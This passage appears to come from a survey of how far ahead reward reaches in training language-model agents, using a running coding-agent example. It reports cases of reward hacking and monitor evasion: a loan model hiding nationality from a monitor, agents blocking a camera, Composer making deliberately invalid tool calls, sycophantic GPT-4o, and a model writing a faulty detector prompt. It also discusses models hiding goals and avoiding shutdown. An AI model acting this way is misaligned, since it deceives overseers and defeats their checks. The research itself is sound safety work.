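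The proof assumes that the skill for each step has its own parameters and that training on later steps doesn't damage earlier ones. It also doesn't explain why the random mix, which included plenty of short chains, left the model worse than before on every chain of two or more problems.

In both the theory and GORP's sparse example, a uniformly random policy gets each step right with probability 1/A, so the number of samples needed to get all T steps right grows as A^T. With a pretrained model, the model's own success rate per step replaces 1/A, and a curriculum raises that rate before the task gets longer.

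Training time does not always grow exponentially with task length. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) varied the depth of synthetic logic proofs and counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The count followed a power law in depth, with an exponent between 1.05 and 2.60 depending on how expressive the logic was, so doubling the depth took about 2 to 6 times as many steps. This result covers only the depths tested. A careful curriculum also made training faster and more stable. Zhang's survey makes a similar point about noise in agent training. The variance of the update depends on the baseline and on which attempts the model produces, so no multiplier based on length alone applies everywhere.

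The same difficulty affects forecasts that use the time a task takes to estimate how much training it requires. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that the required training grows with a task's horizon, and finds the empirical evidence inconclusive. It argues that curricula and transfer from other tasks reduce the required training so much that applying the idea directly gives poor estimates for long tasks.

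### Longer limits can make learning easier or harder

Raising an agent's turn limit lengthens its maximum reward horizon, but the effect on difficulty depends on the task. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents with a fixed limit of 20 interactions learned slowly at first because of noisy credit assignment. Agents with long limits still did better on sites that required exploration, such as a content management system, but the limit made little difference on a simpler Reddit-like site. If the limit is too short to finish the task, the success rate is zero whatever the batch size.

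*Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes a point beyond which extra interactions use more compute without improving results. Its method raises or lowers the interaction limit during training to track that point.

### Estimating difficulty before training

For the coding agent, the most useful measurement is the starting model's pass rate. Measuring it requires no assumptions about gaps or vocabulary, but it requires enough attempts. Two passes in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 65%. If none of 300 attempts passes, the rate is probably below 1%. If only one attempt in 100,000 fixes a bug, the developers would need to generate about two billion tokens, on average, to get one pass.

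When the rate is that low, they can look for an easier version of the task, such as one where the bug report names the faulty file or the repository already contains part of the fix. Measuring the pass rate on several such versions shows where a curriculum could start. Comparing the rates also shows which part of the task is hard, which they couldn't learn from H or the reward horizon.

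## Which real-world consequences can reach the reward

The coding agent's test suite runs as soon as the agent stops. If the patch passes and then breaks in production three months later, its reward is still 1. No formula covers this part of the horizon. Determining it requires knowing what information the grader has and when the last of it arrives.

### Long in tokens, short in consequences

Wang and colleagues list seven components of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to things outside the agent, participating agents and sessions. A run can be long by some of these measures but not others. Runs on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, while RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, fixes clock time at up to eight hours.

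The run in which an agent renamed its own account and messaged the wrong colleague took 98 actions and 22 minutes but contained only two external mutations. A grader that checks whether the agent cloned the repository and started the server would give this run a 0, the same score it would give an agent that asked the right colleague and got no reply. The renamed account would count against the agent only if the grader also checked the list of users.

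The coding agent writes 20,000 tokens over 40 turns. At 30 seconds per turn, it works for 20 minutes. If it edits a copy of the repository, its changes affect nothing outside that copy until the maintainers merge the patch, which happens after the agent has received its reward.

The grader may also score something that the agent didn't produce. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then written a final answer. Those were not training runs, but in training, a grader that scored such an answer would reward or penalize the agent's tokens for text that no agent wrote.

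### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode from the *intuitive episode*. The incentivized episode is the time span that training actively punishes a model for ignoring. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the developers call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. For the coding agent, the intuitive episode is the 40 turns plus the test run.

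The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode often match, because the environment resets after the reward and one attempt has no obvious way to affect the next. But if the training code splits a run at a summary and rewards only the last piece, the incentivized episode is shorter than the intuitive one.

The effective horizon can also be longer than an episode. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose developers treat each day as an episode. Each day, the agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the 1. This fits the policy gradient algebra, since yesterday's gift doesn't depend on today's action and so cancels on average, like any reward that arrives before a token. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action,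 sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time. An agent that has been giving is more likely to receive a gift on any given day, so its average for "give" can include more days with gifts.

For the coding agent, this matters if successive attempts share one repository, so that tidying the code today makes tomorrow's bug easier to fix. Carlsmith is unsure of the details for some policy-gradient setups, and recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments. Selecting between whole models based on their later results can add another route, which the next section covers.

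Under Carlsmith's causal test, a consequence belongs to the incentivized episode only if it happens and then influences the updates. The length of the training run is therefore an upper bound, and the limit for a particular action is the time left until the last update. In a six-month run, that limit is six months for an action on the first day and at most a week for one in the final week. The production failure could affect the coding agent's reward only if the agent wrote the patch in the first half of such a run and somebody passed the incident report to the grader.

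An incident can also affect training without extending the horizon. Suppose the maintainers add a test for the failure to the suite, and the model later tries to fix the same bug again. A fragile patch now scores 0 within minutes. The incident has changed what training rewards, but each new attempt still has a horizon of 20 minutes, and the original attempt keeps its reward of 1.

### Graders who predict

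A grader who forecasts consequences is harder to classify. In an example from Carlsmith, a model acts, a human immediately predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring, and the model is updated based on that prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the update can be identical to one made after the coins arrive. Carlsmith still leaves predictions out of the definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that they are one way short episodes can produce a model that optimizes over long periods.

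Ordinary chatbot training already involves forecasts of real-world consequences. As Carlsmith points out, a lab that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The grader scores the refusal long before the bomb would go off.

Forecasts are attractive because waiting for outcomes is slow. If the coding agent's developers waited three months for each batch's results before generating the next, they would get four updates a year. Carlsmith makes a similar point about training a model to maximize a company's profit over a year, and describes rewarding actions that look likely to raise long-term profit instead. These assessments will plausibly miss differences that the outcomes would show. A supervisor might correctly judge that a strategy will make the company successful in three years but fail to see that it also harms outsiders.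 A reward given after three years could account for the harm.

Errors that the model can influence are a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer reads each of the coding agent's passing patches and approves it if it looks unlikely to fail in production. The reviewer approves 90% of sound patches and 40% of fragile ones, but a long, confident comment raises approval of fragile patches to 70%. A reward given after three months in production would be 1 higher for a sound patch than for a fragile one, and the comment would not change it. With the reviewer's approval as the reward, a sound patch earns only 0.5 more on average, and adding the comment to a fragile patch earns 0.3 more. Once the agent has learned to add the comment, the gain from writing a sound patch falls to 0.2.

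Rewarding an AI based on a forecast works much better when the grader is hard to fool. Carlsmith imagines someone who can't devise a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year but can recognize good next steps towards it. An AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggested step could help this person pursue the year-long goal. If the AI can persuade its supervisor to reward bad steps, the supervisor gets plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith distinguishes such plans from ones that aim at an AI takeover.

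### Letting the grader see a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far immediate ratings can drift from real results. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A shopper with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked questions and then bought one of three items or none. Utility was −1 for an item that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid.

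A language model played both the shopper and the judge. When the judge rated the conversation immediately, ratings rose during training while utility fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the items lacked. With reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the judge instead gave its rating after a model simulated the result of the purchase, and utility rose along with the ratings.

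The researchers also tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants rated the service twice, once before and once after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
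| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before the outcome, so a reward fixed at the end of the conversation would not have reflected the difference.

Simulated hindsight is still a prediction in Carlsmith's sense, since training doesn't wait for a real purchase. But the simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot told the shopper, so although it can be wrong about televisions, the chatbot can't mislead it by lying. Liang and colleagues tested only simple choices, and they expect longer chains of consequences to need more adaptive simulations.

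For the coding agent, a similar method would replay three months of recorded user traffic against the patch before assigning the reward. This might take hours instead of months. It would catch the production failure if the recording contained the situation that triggers it.

### Short optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep outcomes away from the grader. Their worry is the *multi-step reward hack*, a plan in which several actions together earn a high reward that the designers wouldn't want to give. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each step only on

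r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, which is the same as setting gamma to 0 per step. All the foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer.

If the coding agent opened the right file in turn 12, an overseer who knew the code base might give that action an approval of +0.2, which is its true advantage. Training would then push the agent in the same direction as before, even though the test result did not affect the reward for turn 12. If the agent instead did something in turn 12 that would let it cheat in turn 30, and the overseer saw no value in that action, turn 12 would get no credit for the cheating.

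The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- *Writing tests and code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases, then a solution, and got rewards for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its solutions did worse on hidden, high-quality tests.
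- *Loan decisions.* The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality matched the right answer every time and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, which a monitor almost never caught. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
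- *Blocking a camera.* In a small gridworld, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. Agents with longer optimization horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second box. Agents with a horizon of one step didn't.

In the camera experiment, the researchers also made the overseer's estimates less accurate. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it performed strongly without the cheating.

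They then set the approval for the loan summary to the quality of the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model went back to encoding nationality. This is consistent with Carlsmith's causal test, because an event after the summary was again influencing the summary's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce an approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to the coding agent's turn 12.

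| How the overseer sets the approval | Last event that can change it |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Turn 12 |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Turn 12 |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast made after turn 12 |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or the real environment | The result of the overseer's attempt |
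| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The result of the simulated run |
| Waits for the real result | The real test run |

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market can fail even when no outcome reaches the reward. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score, and so raise the approval for hiding it.

MONA would struggle to teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognize, such as the AlphaGo move that baffled top players until after the game. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and the model still has an incentive to make an action look better than it is. In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised trying better monitoring first.

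*RLHS* found that showing the grader outcomes reduces cheating, while *MONA* found that it can bring cheating back, probably because the outcome measures differed in quality. The outcome in the *RLHS* shop tracked what the customer needed, but the outcome in the *MONA* loan task rewarded a decision that the designers had ruled out. For the coding agent, waiting for production incidents would help because they are hard to fake, but test results would be a much worse outcome to wait for if the agent can edit the tests.

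### Training on live use

Some companies train on what real users do. Cursor Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, gets its reward from whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of this reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a new version of the model and collecting data from it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

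RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A suggestion that the user accepts and deletes a minute later still counts as a success.

User feedback takes longer to reach Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, and that a full cycle from collecting data to releasing a new version takes about five hours. They expect the wait to grow as agents work in the background and users check in only every few hours. The feedback would be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

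Composer also learned to exploit gaps in what reached the reward. The training code originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward handling in both cases.

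Other projects train a predictor on live data and use its predictions as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. During reinforcement learning, this model scores new responses that no user has seen, so updates don't have to wait for user reactions. In live tests, the strongest version raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%. Optimizing this reward too strongly could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

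Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, meaning whether a user is still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. Meta did not use retention as the reward, and the researchers warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Retention therefore influenced the choice of signal, but it can't correct the reward for any particular response. The correlation may also arise because enthusiastic users give more hearts and would have stayed anyway.

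In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) predicted whether users of Meta's AI characters would continue a conversation within ten minutes. Of the five user signals they tried, they kept continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The researchers also ran seven-day tests of new versions on users, but those results compare whole models and aren't part of the reward for a single reply.

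| System | Signal | Time until the signal | Does the update wait for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLinf code completion | User accepts the suggestion | Up to 10 seconds | Yes |
| Cursor Tab | User accepts the suggestion | Next training step 1.5 to 2 hours later | Yes |
| Composer | User's response to an edit | Within an hour | Yes |
| Meta's AI characters | User continues the chat | Up to 10 minutes | No, a model predicts it |
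| Meta AI | Heart reaction | No fixed limit | No, a model predicts it |

Rewarding a model for its immediate effects on users can reinforce the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. Users had liked the model in small live tests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

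Waiting longer for a reward also means training on text from an older version of the model. At one new version every five hours, Composer would go through about 430 versions in three months. A reward based on whether a patch had failed by then would apply to text written about 430 versions earlier, and Cursor's team considers even a small mismatch of this kind a difficulty.

### Dating the last event that can change a reward

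The answers to a few questions usually settle how far the horizon extends in calendar time:

1. What does the grader have as input, and does any of it come from after the agent stops?
2. Is the score a measurement or a forecast? If it is a forecast, can the model's own output sway it?
3. Until what date can somebody revise a stored score, for example after a complaint or an incident?
4. When does the last update that uses this attempt take place, including any later training on saved attempts?
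5. What carries over from one attempt to the next, such as a shared repository, a memory file or a user's account?

The last question matters because the end of a user session doesn't show whether an episode has ended. Chen and colleagues note that one episode can span several user sessions, and one session can contain several episodes.

If nothing carries over, the horizon ends at the last change to the score or the last update, whichever comes first. For example, if the coding agent's training run continues for 60 days after an attempt, the horizon for that attempt is at most 60 days.

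| How the developers grade the attempt | Last event that can change its reward |
| --- | --- |
| Tests only | The test run, 20 minutes after the first token |
| Tests and a reviewer's forecast of production failures | The forecast, on the same day |
| Tests and a merge decision within a week | The merge decision, by day 7 |
| Tests and incident reports for 30 days | An incident on day 30 |
| Tests and incident reports for a year | An incident just before day 60 |

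The production failure comes after day 90, so it can't change the reward in any of these setups. To include it, the developers would have to accept incident reports for more than three months, keep training for at least as long, and apply the late penalty to tokens that a much older version of the model wrote.

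## Testing whether a trained model looks further ahead than its rewards

The settings, the training code and the grader give a predicted horizon. If the coding agent's reward comes only from the tests and every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the repository, the prediction is 20,000 tokens, 40 turns and 20 minutes. The prediction may be wrong because some part of training reinforces behaviour for effects that come later than that. Even if it is right, the model may have learned goals that extend further ahead than its rewards. Experiments can detect unexpected reinforcement fairly well, but they are much worse at detecting unexpected goals.

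### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small environments that test whether a learning algorithm is as short-sighted as its designers intended. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from any other learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

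Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Some users are harder to predict than others, so driving them away would raise the score. This incentive exists from the start, but it stays hidden when the recommender learns from each click separately, because that training doesn't account for how its choices affect who comes back. If the developers then train twenty recommenders and repeatedly copy the most accurate ones, they favour recommenders whose unpredictable users have left, so behaviour can change even though the reward is the same.

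### A game against one's past self

One of the tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if gamma is above 0.5. The researchers set gamma to 0, so a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect. It would then earn −1/2 per round, although always cooperating would earn it 0. A learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

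The basic learner was a single number that set the probability of defecting, trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. It passed the test and almost never cooperated, as the policy-gradient argument in the previous section predicts.

The result changed with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still had a gamma of 0 and the ranking used only the reward from the last round of each interval.

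Selection over several rounds partly explains the cooperation, because a learner that cooperated earlier scores better in the round that counts. But cooperation also survived when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and overwrites another. In the next round the copy earns 1/2 and the original defector earns −1/2, because it now plays against its own defection. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the next copy comes from a cooperator, which stops defection from spreading.

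The researchers used different algorithms to separate these two explanations. When they replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE learner that optimized total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning with gamma at 0 and no selection failed because its current and previous moves were correlated, as described in the previous section.

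To produce the Q-learning failure, the researchers had to fix the starting state to "cooperated" and give the learner one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect. With them, 10 of 30 runs mostly cooperated, and the estimated values of both moves stayed near −0.07. Some runs were still cooperating after 50,000 rounds. This shows that a gamma of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence about how often learners with a gamma of 0 fail to be short-sighted in practice.

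### What context swapping repairs

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive, and the selection step ranks that other learner higher. If there are more learners than rounds between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

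In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping didn't work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Swapping had no clear effect on that drift, and it slowed learning when used without population-based training. The researchers think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders whose accuracy was above 60%, so a weak learner can look safe before it has learned to respond to the incentive.

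Giving the coding agent a fresh copy of the repository for every attempt is simpler and stronger than swapping. Nothing the agent does then helps any later attempt, which removes the incentive instead of hiding it.

### The same routes in language model training

*Selection among checkpoints.* Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best. Carlsmith counts researchers' choices between training methods as a hazy outer loop of this kind, and thinks it is generally weak enough to ignore compared with gradient descent. The small amount of information involved supports this view. Picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits, whereas the population-based runs that failed made many selections from large populations.

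The horizon of selection also depends on what the selection measures. A benchmark run in a clean environment can't reward a checkpoint for anything it did during training. But suppose the coding agent's developers release four versions to different maintainers, wait three months, and keep the version with the fewest production incidents. No patch's reward changes, but the production failure now affects which weights are kept. The selection has a three-month horizon, even if each update has a 20-minute horizon.

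A model that is repeatedly deployed and retrained on interactions with its users, as Cursor's is, helps produce the situations it will face in the next round. Carlsmith was unsure whether policy gradients could reinforce cooperation here, because an agent that happens to start in a good situation gets more reward than expected, and training might credit its current action. This misplaced credit averages out if the same model produced all the data, because the current action is then independent of the earlier one that created the situation.

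Combining data from several versions of the model can break that independence. Suppose one version cooperates 90% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma above and another cooperates 10% of the time, each playing against its own past. In the combined data, 82% of cooperative moves follow a cooperative move, compared with 18% of defections. Cooperating then earns −0.18 on average and defecting −0.32, so an update with one shared baseline pushes towards cooperation, even with gamma at 0. Asynchronous training mixes versions like this. Comparing only attempts that start from the same state removes the effect, so it is worth checking that each GRPO group shares a starting state.

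*Memory between episodes.* Some training methods reward cross-episode foresight on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4B model up to three attempts at a task, with its earlier attempts and its own written reflections still in view. The return of an action is

G = (return within this attempt) + Σ_k γ_traj^k · (return of the k-th later attempt)

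With LaMer's default γ_traj of 0.6, the third attempt's reward has a weight of 0.36 in the first attempt's return, and the reward from the next attempt also trains the reflection. If the coding agent had three attempts of 20,000 tokens under this rule, its reward horizon would be 60,000 tokens. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary baseline in the study.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
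| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, the model gave up some success on the first attempt for more success overall, as the objective implies. If each MineSweeper success counts as a reward of 1, this trade is worthwhile only when γ_traj is above about 0.36. If a model behaved this way when its developers believed its attempts were independent, that would suggest the calculated horizon is wrong.

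*MAGE* (2026) also has a within-episode and a cross-episode discount, but it rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. With two episodes and a cross-episode discount of 0.6, the first episode's return is R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁), or 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂, so failing and then succeeding earns a higher return than succeeding and then failing. The printed formula also adds the full return of each later episode, which already includes the episodes after it. Code that followed this formula literally would give the third episode a weight of 0.72 in the first episode's return instead of 0.36. That may only be a notation error, but it is a reason to measure the weights the code uses.

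### Building the test for a language model

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the original tests, proposes two ways to run the prisoner's dilemma on a language model. One is to describe the game in a prompt. The result is hard to interpret because it may depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may just be imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. The other is to fine-tune the model in the game with gamma set to 0. According to the post, cooperation after this training would be fairly strong evidence that the system is malign and would call for extreme caution.

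That conclusion seems too strong given the Q-learning result, where an ordinary algorithm with no hidden motives cooperated in a third of runs. The post also acknowledges that the original paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognize the test and defect on purpose. One reply suggests using situations far from the training text, such as an invented language. No published run of this test on a language model from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

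A version for the coding agent could hide the dilemma in ordinary work. Attempts come in pairs that share a repository, and the developers grade each attempt separately. Writing a clean helper function uses up turns and lowers the first attempt's pass rate by ten points, but raises the second's by twenty. The developers would train the model under four conditions:

1. They reset the repository between attempts, which shows how often the model tidies code out of habit.
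2. They keep the repository and give each attempt only its own reward.
3. They keep the repository and give the first attempt both rewards.
4. They keep the repositories but pass them between differently trained copies of the model.

Tidying should decline about as fast in the second condition as in the first. If it doesn't, the training process has revealed an incentive that the configuration was supposed to hide, and the fourth condition tests whether swapping removes that incentive. The third condition checks whether the model learns to tidy when both rewards count. If it doesn't, its failure to tidy in the other conditions isn't evidence about its horizon.

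Distinguishing a 10% tidying rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 attempts per condition, but the number of training runs matters more. If a setup fails in one run out of three, as Q-learning did, three runs have a 30% chance of all passing. Bringing that chance below 5% takes eight runs.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, show why the control condition is necessary. In their simulator, a model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the model's notes are its only memory. In some versions, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. Other versions lack this effect but look identical on the first day. Over the quarter, Claude Fable 5.1 extended its protection against short deliveries by 13 percentage points when customers reacted and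 by 26 points when they didn't. Without the control, the 13-point rise would look like learning from consequences. None of the nine models in this analysis showed a clearly larger rise in the reactive version after day 14, though two were already covering nearly everything by then.

This study tests ability, since the models' task is to maximize the quarter's profit. Bansal and colleagues found that the models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 21.4% of 323 quarters with reactive customers, and that they also protected all their customers within three days in only 3.7%. A language model could therefore appear short-sighted in a test because it handles delayed effects badly, and a more capable model trained in the same way might not.

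### Goals that extend past the episode

A clean result would show that training doesn't reinforce cross-episode behaviour, but not which goal the model has learned, because goals with different time spans can produce the same behaviour in training. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model may earn the same reward whether its goal is "maximize coins in the next ten minutes" or "maximize coins over all time". Training could produce the second goal because it is simpler, or because a simpler goal frees up capacity for finding coins.

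Carlsmith also thinks that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, even though training doesn't reward those goals. A model trained on month-long episodes still gets no reward for anything after the month, and loses reward if it sacrifices results within the month for later ones. But it gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and planning for them, and a model with a long-term goal could use those habits. He has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify it by simplicity, since "five minutes" isn't obviously simpler than "a month".

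The argument about habits seems the stronger of the two, and part of it is testable. Kim and colleagues found that training on short tasks improved performance on longer ones, so planning ability can extend past the training length. Their tasks can't show whether goals extend in the same way.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes another way a model that pursues reward for its own sake could come to look beyond the episode. Text about AI usually refers to a system by its model name, and character training gives all copies of a model one identity, so a model might understand "my reward" as the reward of every copy, including those in other episodes. The evidence so far is weak. In one experiment, a model that researchers had deliberately made prone to cheating wrote a faulty prompt for a cheating detector, although nobody would use the detector in that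 episode.

The main argument that training would remove goals extending beyond the current episode is that these goals lower reward whenever episodes affect each other. For example, in a training method called confessions, the model has to report honestly, in a separate episode, on what it did earlier. A model that protects its other episodes would hide its earlier cheating and score lower. Similar pressure would arise if several copies worked on one code base and each was rewarded for its own subtask, because helping the others takes time. A small change to the weights might also be enough to turn a model that cares about all its episodes into one that cares only about the current one.

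This reply conflicts with the advice to reset everything between attempts. A reset removes any reward for cross-episode planning, but it also removes the situations in which a cross-episode goal would lower the score, so the goal could survive training. Mixing in some episodes that affect each other but are rewarded separately would create training pressure against the goal. The post predicts that this pressure would either change the goal or teach the model to hide it until training is over. Among near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, it assigns 55% to those that care only about the current episode, 25% to those that look further and protect that goal, and 20% to those that look further without protecting it. These are one writer's estimates and aren't based on measurements.

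Behaviour in training doesn't easily distinguish these cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* identifies three families of motivation that fit training about equally well: seeking influence over the deployed model or something close to it, such as reward; seeking something this influence would bring; and a mixture of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who saw the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 late in training often called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", but answers that "we can't tell what it is".

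Newer tests measure a related property, reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what the developer wants or about what the grader rewards when the two differ. But the definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval in itself and one that seeks approval now to gain influence later. These models differ in how far ahead their goals extend, so a high score doesn't establish a model's horizon.

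### How long a model keeps working

The length of training examples visibly affects a model's behaviour. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8B Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger model's work in a command-line terminal. They kept only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each example and tested each version with eight attempts per task.

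| Tokens kept | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes that included recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

The 4K model tended to stop too early. The 16K model succeeded on about as many attempts as the 12K model, but its successful runs averaged 12.7 steps, against 10.8 for the 12K model. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. They also say longer examples taught models to recover from errors, but the share of successes that involved a recovery was 78% at 4K and 74% to 75% at every other length. The longer examples seem to have produced more successes both with and without a recovery.

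These models learned by imitation, with no reward and no discount, so the cutoff isn't a reward horizon. The results also don't show that a model trained on longer examples has longer-term goals. An 8K model saw fewer examples of how a long job ends than a 16K model did, which is enough to explain a difference in when they stop. So persistence through a 60-turn task would be poor evidence that the coding agent has a far-sighted goal. Giving up reward in one episode for a benefit in another would be better evidence.

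### Gamma and the power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Turner and colleagues is the best-known formal link between horizon and risk. It measures an agent's power in a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V* is the best achievable discounted return under the reward function R. Power depends only on the next step's rewards when gamma is close to 0, and on which long-run outcomes the agent can still reach when gamma is close to 1.

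The theorems rely on symmetry. If one action gives the agent a copy of every option that another action offers, plus others, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" means that reshuffling the rewards of any reward function among the states produces at least as many functions that favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. This holds at any gamma. In a stronger version, which applies when gamma approaches 1, optimal agents tend to steer towards larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so tend to avoid any single final state, such as being switched off.

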